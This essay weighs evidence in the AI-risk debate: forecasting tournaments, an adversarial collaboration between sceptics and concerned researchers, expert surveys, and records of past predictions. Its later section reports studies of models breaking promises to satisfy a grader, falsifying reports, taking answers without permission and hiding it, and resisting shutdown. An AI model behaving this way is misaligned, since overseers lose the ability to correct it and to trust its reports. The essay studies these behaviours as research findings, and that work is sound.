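Repeated warnings about the same thing need separate treatment. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor who tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. A doctor who objects again at each higher dose will keep being wrong until the dose that does harm, so one should expect a string of false alarms from a cautious person approaching a real danger. This is a fair defence of someone who said each dose might be unsafe, but a much weaker one of someone who said each time that the patient would probably die.

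### The burden of proof

Hanson wrote during the 2008 debate that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why a sudden takeover was more likely than it seemed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that spending heavily on AI risk now would require a compelling reason, because people will understand the problem better later. Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk in 2023 that people worried about AI risk needed to make a more convincing case. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that only the people calling for restrictions have to justify their numbers.

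People who are worried about AI risk put the burden of proof on the sceptics. Cappelen and colleagues ask them to explain how humanity will survive. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that AI researchers not knowing what will happen is itself a bad sign, just as it would be if security engineers didn't understand the system they were supposed to protect.

Rules about the burden of proof make sense for decisions. A criminal court that is unsure acquits, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. A drug regulator that is unsure withholds approval, because the drug might do harm. Both may think the evidence is evenly balanced, and their rules don't change that assessment. Similarly, a sceptic can reasonably say that the case for restricting AI is not strong enough to act on, but can't infer from this that the risk is low.

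Each side could more usefully say how high the probability would have to be before it supported a given measure. If a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe, and the loss it prevents is a hundred times its cost, it is worth taking at any probability above 1%. Hanson and Yudkowsky's estimates for a sudden takeover fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so they would have to resolve their disagreement about the probability to agree on this precaution. If the loss were ten thousand times the cost, the threshold would be 0.01%, and both estimates might be above it. Hanson could still object that the same money would do more good later, and Yudkowsky would have to answer that objection.

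## What happened when the two sides were made to debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky chose their own questions, and neither had to show that he understood the other. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has brought worried experts and sceptical forecasters together, given both sides the same questions, with definitions and dates, and asked them to persuade each other.

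### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The other 80 were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war and disease. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

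Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but no one would be left to reward for correctly predicting human extinction. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored well if those predictions were close. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

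The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. (Extinction here included any fall in the population below 5,000.) For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reported that views hardly converged during the tournament.

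The sceptics used mechanistic arguments as well as track records. Some teams pointed out that AI had fallen short of earlier forecasts of its progress. But teams also looked for a step that would fail in the causal chain leading to extinction. One thought the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people was perhaps the most common argument against extinction, and another noted that two million people live in the Sahara.

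Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour, or had changed the world as much as that would. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what happens after such AI exists, which Carlsmith's later premises address.

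People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate for extinction was 0.088%. This would be a reason to prefer low estimates if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting catastrophes, but nobody knows whether they are. The superforecasters also beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps just because they belong to a small community and talk to each other a lot.

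Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. Both patterns fit this explanation, but the first could also reflect a consistent view, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s should make an alarming forecast for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

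The gap in probabilities mattered less to how participants would spend money. Both groups said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 divided among the various risks.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers doubted that the tournament involved much debate. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant complained that team discussion had dwindled, and another had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

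The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

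The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and argued their case well. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

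Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and arranged for them to question AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, during which the two had to summarise each other's views.

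Sceptics and a concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. During the debate, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times at the end.

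The debate may not have caused even this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that people would survive. The project's definition did not count that outcome as a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith considers permanent disempowerment very likely to be an existential catastrophe. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

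The two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median answer was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

### Could they state each other's case?

The concerned participants could summarise the sceptics' arguments, which suggests that the two sides had not simply misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the sceptics' side. One of them, under the pseudonym Stella, stated the track-record argument as well as most sceptics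 do, writing that long chains of reasoning about vague concepts are suspect because "as a reference class, these types of arguments are often wrong".

The sceptics also described most of the concerned group's case accurately, including instrumental convergence and the commercial pressure to be careless. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right.

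Rosenberg and colleagues call their results moderate evidence against the idea that misunderstanding explains the disagreement, which seems fair. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without thinking hard about what would follow if it were true. But the sceptics had spent two working weeks on the subject, so it is hard to argue that they had never engaged with the case for AI risk.

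### How to score a crux

Perhaps the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, and would agree once they saw who was right. To test this, the organisers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030.

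Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an imaginary participant, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average out to her present one:

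0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

A good crux for Alice is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change her probability of catastrophe a lot. An event that would terrify her but is almost certain not to happen scores badly, because she will probably learn nothing from it. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the change on a logarithmic scale, since they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They then compared it with what Alice would learn from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen. Her question was worth about 2% of the oracle's answer, comparable to the concerned group's best questions.

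The report uses a related score for how much a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The report illustrates this with a typical pair, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

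| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they will | 15% | 31.5% | |

Averaging the pair's odds gives a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale, the reduction is just over 5%.

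Blake and Yael would disagree more if testers found the abilities. The gap is likely to shrink only because both think the tests will probably find nothing, in which case Yael will worry less. If testers did find them, the median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but the concerned group's median would be about 25%. The two groups would still be far apart after the kind of demonstration that sceptics say they want.

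People can be open to changing their minds and still produce a low score. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 1 in 10 chance of ever raising it to 1%, because then their estimate should already be higher. Two groups this far apart were bound to expect that most single questions would leave them far apart.

The table shows how the groups' medians would change after five possible events. The medians were 25% and 0.1% before accounting for any of these events.

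| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction by AI reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
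| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI pursue the right goals | 5% / 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five safety researchers, including Christiano. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants assumed people with good judgement would change their minds only if they had seen new evidence, and were not planning to copy their peers.

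They also take the results as a sign of whom each side trusts, since the median sceptic would not react at all if the safety researchers became less worried. That comparison is not quite fair. Sceptics were asked about superforecasters becoming more worried, which left plenty of room to raise their own estimates, but about safety researchers becoming less worried, when a sceptic already at 0.1% has little room to go lower. Asking how sceptics would react if the safety researchers doubled their estimates would have been a better test of trust.

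Several popular topics did not matter to the median participant in either group, who would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year, if the US government required testing of AI systems before release, or if researchers published four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and a sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. Another laboratory demonstration may therefore not settle the argument.

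All these conditional forecasts are unreliable. The organisers asked participants twice how high they would put the risk after two separate incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median answer was 37% when they had ten minutes and 17% when they had an hour. The second figure is lower than their estimate without any incidents. They had also said that new policies would barely affect their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

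So the project gives little support to the idea that different expectations about the 2020s cause the disagreement. But it asked participants about only one event at a time, and a run of surprises could change people's views much more than any one of them alone.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

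The two groups disagreed about when these outcomes would happen. The median probability of one of these outcomes occurring before 2100 was 35% in the concerned group and 7.6% among the sceptics. For the years from 2200 to 3023, it was 1% in the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three sceptics answered "never".

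The sceptics expected such a long delay after AI had mastered most mental work partly because they thought a few important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

I would not make much of how close 30% and 40% are, because nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead and the outcomes covered range from extinction to widespread misery. The groups still disagreed widely about whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, with median probabilities of 12% and 0.02%. But the thousand-year figures show that these sceptics did not dismiss AI as another false alarm. One of them, using the pseudonym Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

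Agreeing on a forecast would not always help, because participants could interpret the same event in opposite ways. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said neither. Some thought it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

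### Theory and the normal pace of change

Rosenberg and colleagues' remaining explanation is that the groups disagreed about how to think about the future in general. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of specific events rarely happen. The concerned participants trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics had in mind the claim that AI would end a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, and the concerned group the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer.

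Teshi, one of the concerned participants, said the two groups multiplied different probabilities. Sceptics list the things that must all happen for humanity to die out, and multiplying their probabilities gives a small chance of extinction. Concerned people do the same for survival and get a small chance of survival. Carlsmith's six premises follow the sceptics' method. Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories follow neither method, because any one of them would be enough to save humanity. Someone who gives every uncertain claim a 50% chance gets a 1.6% risk of disaster from six steps that must all happen, but a 98.4% risk from six conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. The choice of method could therefore produce a large disagreement by itself. The organisers could have tested whether it did here by asking each group to redo its estimate using the other's method.

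This explanation fits the participants' comments better than the others, but the evidence for it is also the weakest, because it comes from the researchers' reading of the discussions and not from a test. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether the concerned participants trust multi-step theories on other subjects. If they trust them only for AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Another reader thought the difference in style might result from the disagreement rather than cause it. A sceptic can simply point out that nothing like this has happened before, but anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, and that explanation will have several steps.

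A third reader accepted this but replied that arguments which are hard to make are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record is strong evidence that an argument is weak. That seems too harsh, because superforecasters earned their record on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two, where assuming slow change works well. Their skepticism is some evidence against the concerned group's estimates, but it would be stronger evidence if they had shown the same skill at predicting rare breaks with the past.

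The results are evidence against the explanation that people disagree in public because they are answering different questions. Both groups answered the same question, with a written definition and a deadline, and they still disagreed. Clearer questions would improve the public debate but probably not end it.

It is also not unusual for opponents to leave an adversarial collaboration unpersuaded. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars often had new studies of their own to argue about, while the participants in the AI risk debate had only each other's arguments and that spring's news.

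### Experts who don't know the argument

The sceptics in the 2023 project had studied the case for AI risk, but many AI researchers have not. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

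Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. Others saw it as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

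Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

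He also ran a small experiment, randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. These included a warning by Stuart Russell, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and he found no clear difference between the readings. Participants read for only five minutes, but the sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on it and hardly changed their minds either. Ignorance may well explain why many researchers never discuss the mechanistic argument, but it doesn't explain why people who have studied it still reject it.

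### The 2026 panel

More recently, experts and superforecasters have given similar answers about smaller disasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely AI was, by the end of 2050, to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

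An event of this kind could be far smaller than anything in the argument for existential catastrophe. The damage threshold is a tenth of the one in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and 50 deaths alone would be enough. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI system to seek power. So a forecaster can give such an event a 70% probability and still doubt that AI will cause extinction.

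The experts' estimates of a much larger catastrophe depended on how fast AI improves. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity in some five-year period before 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale. That question is also the main uncertainty in Carlsmith's fifth premise.

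The institute's published highlights give median estimates for catastrophe only from experts, so the two groups' similar answers on smaller harms don't show that superforecasters have moved towards the experts on catastrophe. The figures from the three projects don't form a trend either, because the outcomes, participants and assumptions all changed between projects.

| Project | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Experts or concerned group | Superforecasters or sceptics |
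|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| 2023 collaboration | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 2023 collaboration | More than 60% of people die within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% | |
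| 2026 panel, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% | |
| 2026 panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% | 70% |

The rise in the experts' column between 2022 and 2023 does not show that experts became more afraid of extinction, because the 2023 project recruited its concerned participants because they were worried and its sceptics because they were not. The tournament and the panel are easier to compare, since both asked about the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. But the 12% came from about 30 AI experts who made no assumption about the pace of progress, while the 2% and 10% came from a different group who had to assume one pace or the other.

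## Scoring what each side has predicted about AI

The tournament's participants disagreed mostly about events that are decades away, but some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, as can many that other people made in public. Forecasts of how fast AI would improve, how AI systems would behave and how much harm they would do need separate scores, because someone who foresaw AI winning medals in mathematics could still be wrong about whether it is dangerous.

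### How fast AI has improved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them asked how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows what probability each group gave to the results that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
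|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On each test, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. If the tests were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the right figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single test.

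The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On these questions, experts expected faster progress in their own fields than superforecasters did, so their forecasts were closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

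Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits simple methods.

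One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about existential risk. So far, the correlations between accuracy about real events and estimates of long-term risk have all been close to zero. This is a weak test of anyone's judgement about AI, since the questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. But it weakens one reason for preferring low estimates, which was that participants who were good at predicting other people's opinions had given lower estimates of the risk.

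Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts of AI progress over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A reader who expected whatever they promised in six months to take between six and 18 months would have done well.

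Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September.

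Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024 and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Extending a trend therefore has the same difficulty as choosing a reference class, because the forecaster has to decide which trend to extend.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that most of the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were fairly close, so "almost everyone" is a little strong. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and it scored 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

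The typical forecaster expected too little of AI, but famous predictions give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public forecasts and had settled five by September 2026. Only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Both men expected too much too soon, but five well-known predictions can't show which mistake is more common.

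Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great progress in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was right. The next month, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to the launch of GPT-5 with an essay called *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* AI did get much better, but Newport had asked a question, which can't be scored as a wrong prediction. Sceptics have done better on the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

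Some teams in the 2022 tournament argued that AI would not cause extinction, and one of their reasons was that it kept falling short of forecasts. That reason no longer holds. But the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk stayed far below the experts' even when both groups assumed that very capable AI would arrive, so fast progress alone can't show who is right about the danger.

### How AI systems behave

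The argument for catastrophe also predicts how AI systems will act. Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that merely look safe. This could be true because a system learns to do whatever earns a high score, and so behaves well only when good behaviour earns one.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that tries to get high scores from its grader (the automated process that evaluates its answers) usually acts just like one that tries to do what its developers want. So the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader by training each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing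 the task no matter what and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

The researchers used two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early and one from late in a training run that included no safety training. Both then took a test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its programming task only by breaking that promise.

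| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one, though on some tasks the increase was small or uncertain. Training made much less difference when the documents described users and company leaders as disagreeing and left out the grader.

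These results weaken one of Thorstad's replies to the mechanistic argument. He says that a language model understands what people mean, but a model can understand what its developers want and still do something else. In one transcript, the late version of o3 recalled that the company's leaders treat any broken promise as a failure, worked out that the grader would want the task finished, and broke its promise.

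But pursuing a high score is not the same as pursuing power. When the late version believed that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, which suggests that developers could keep such a model honest as long as they can check its honesty. Højmark and colleagues worry about what it would do with no grader, or if it could take control of the scoring, but their experiment tested neither situation. They also studied only one training run, mostly with short tasks, and acknowledge that training on invented documents might have changed the models in other ways.

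The table compares the argument's main predictions about behaviour with the evidence so far. Most of it comes from this experiment or from work its report reviews.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces goals that developers did not intend | Seen | Late versions of o3 often followed the grader against the wishes of users and developers |
| The problem grows as training continues | Partly seen | It grew in one training run, clearly on some tasks and not on others |
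| Systems behave differently when they think someone is testing them | Partly seen | Some models recognised a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted |
| Systems take access that nobody gave them | Partly seen | In testing, an Anthropic model got hold of the correct answers without permission, then handed in a worse solution to avoid suspicion |
| Systems resist shutdown | Partly seen | Some leading models did so when they had not finished a task |
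| Safety training stops working as systems improve | Unclear | Early evidence suggests that it carries over less well to new situations when a model is more aware of its graders |
| Systems gather money and influence, in incidents of increasing size | Not seen | No known incident comes near the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise |

The shutdown result is close to Russell's remark about fetching the coffee, since the models resisted shutdown when it would have left a task unfinished. Both this result and the unauthorised access fit instrumental convergence, but in each case the model seems to have been acting to complete a task or get a good score. Neither shows a system building up influence for later use.

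Researchers design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. On tests built to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 aimed their final action at the grader in about 40% of transcripts. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs that the model was attending to a grader without saying so in around 5% of the episodes it sampled. A team that looks for misbehaviour and finds none may also be less likely to publish.

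On balance, these findings should raise the probability of Carlsmith's third premise, because people who worried about AI predicted this kind of behaviour before anyone could observe it. The findings are much weaker evidence for his fifth premise, that the damage would grow until people permanently lost control, because someone who thinks institutions would catch such systems in time could have predicted the same laboratory results.

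### Have people cried wolf about AI?

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. Cowen reprinted the post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), adding that GPT-5 was a good product but did not support the more extreme scenarios. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded that the fear of a single dominant model now looked far-fetched.

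Sacks was right that no take-off had occurred, and a close race is evidence against the idea that one project will secretly get far ahead of all the others. It also makes it less likely that any single system could gain the near-absolute power that most of Tarsney's imagined agents would want. But Sacks named no one who had predicted a take-off by 2025, and he allowed that the situation "could change". A close race in 2025 is compatible with a take-off in 2030, and Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on there being a single winner.

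A warning counts as a failed prediction of catastrophe only if it specified what would happen and by when. Several warnings that people mock don't meet that standard. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for disinformation and other abuse, not because it expected a catastrophe. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a disaster. Asking for a precaution is different from predicting what will happen without it, but it is fair to trust people somewhat less if they demand strict rules for models that turn out to be harmless.

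The table lists some forecasts by people worried about AI, including some that are not about catastrophe. The two earliest come from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), a critical review of Yudkowsky's record.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet, probably by 2010, with extinction likely unless superintelligence came first | Wrong |
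| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His own small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong, but a forecast of progress |
| Hinton | AI would soon make radiologists obsolete | Wrong, but not about catastrophe |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years | Open until 2043 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman AI agents able to take control from humanity within a few years | Progress at 70–90% of the predicted speed, catastrophe not yet due |
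| Christiano, 2026 | A high risk of AI takeover within three years | Open until late 2029 |

The only forecast of catastrophe on this list that has clearly failed is about nanotechnology. The list is not a systematic sample, and someone who searched harder might find failed predictions about AI, especially from activists. But Sacks gave no examples to support the charge that prominent researchers keep predicting an AI apocalypse that fails to arrive.

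*AI 2027* shows why progress and harm need separate scores. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of progress. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. These results don't test the part in which AI agents escape human control. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, has also reviewed his 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

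People who publish dates sometimes have to move them, which can make their warnings look like false alarms. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists as further reading an article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Forecasters should change their dates in response to new evidence, but if a date kept receding by a year every year, readers would have good reason to stop relying on it.

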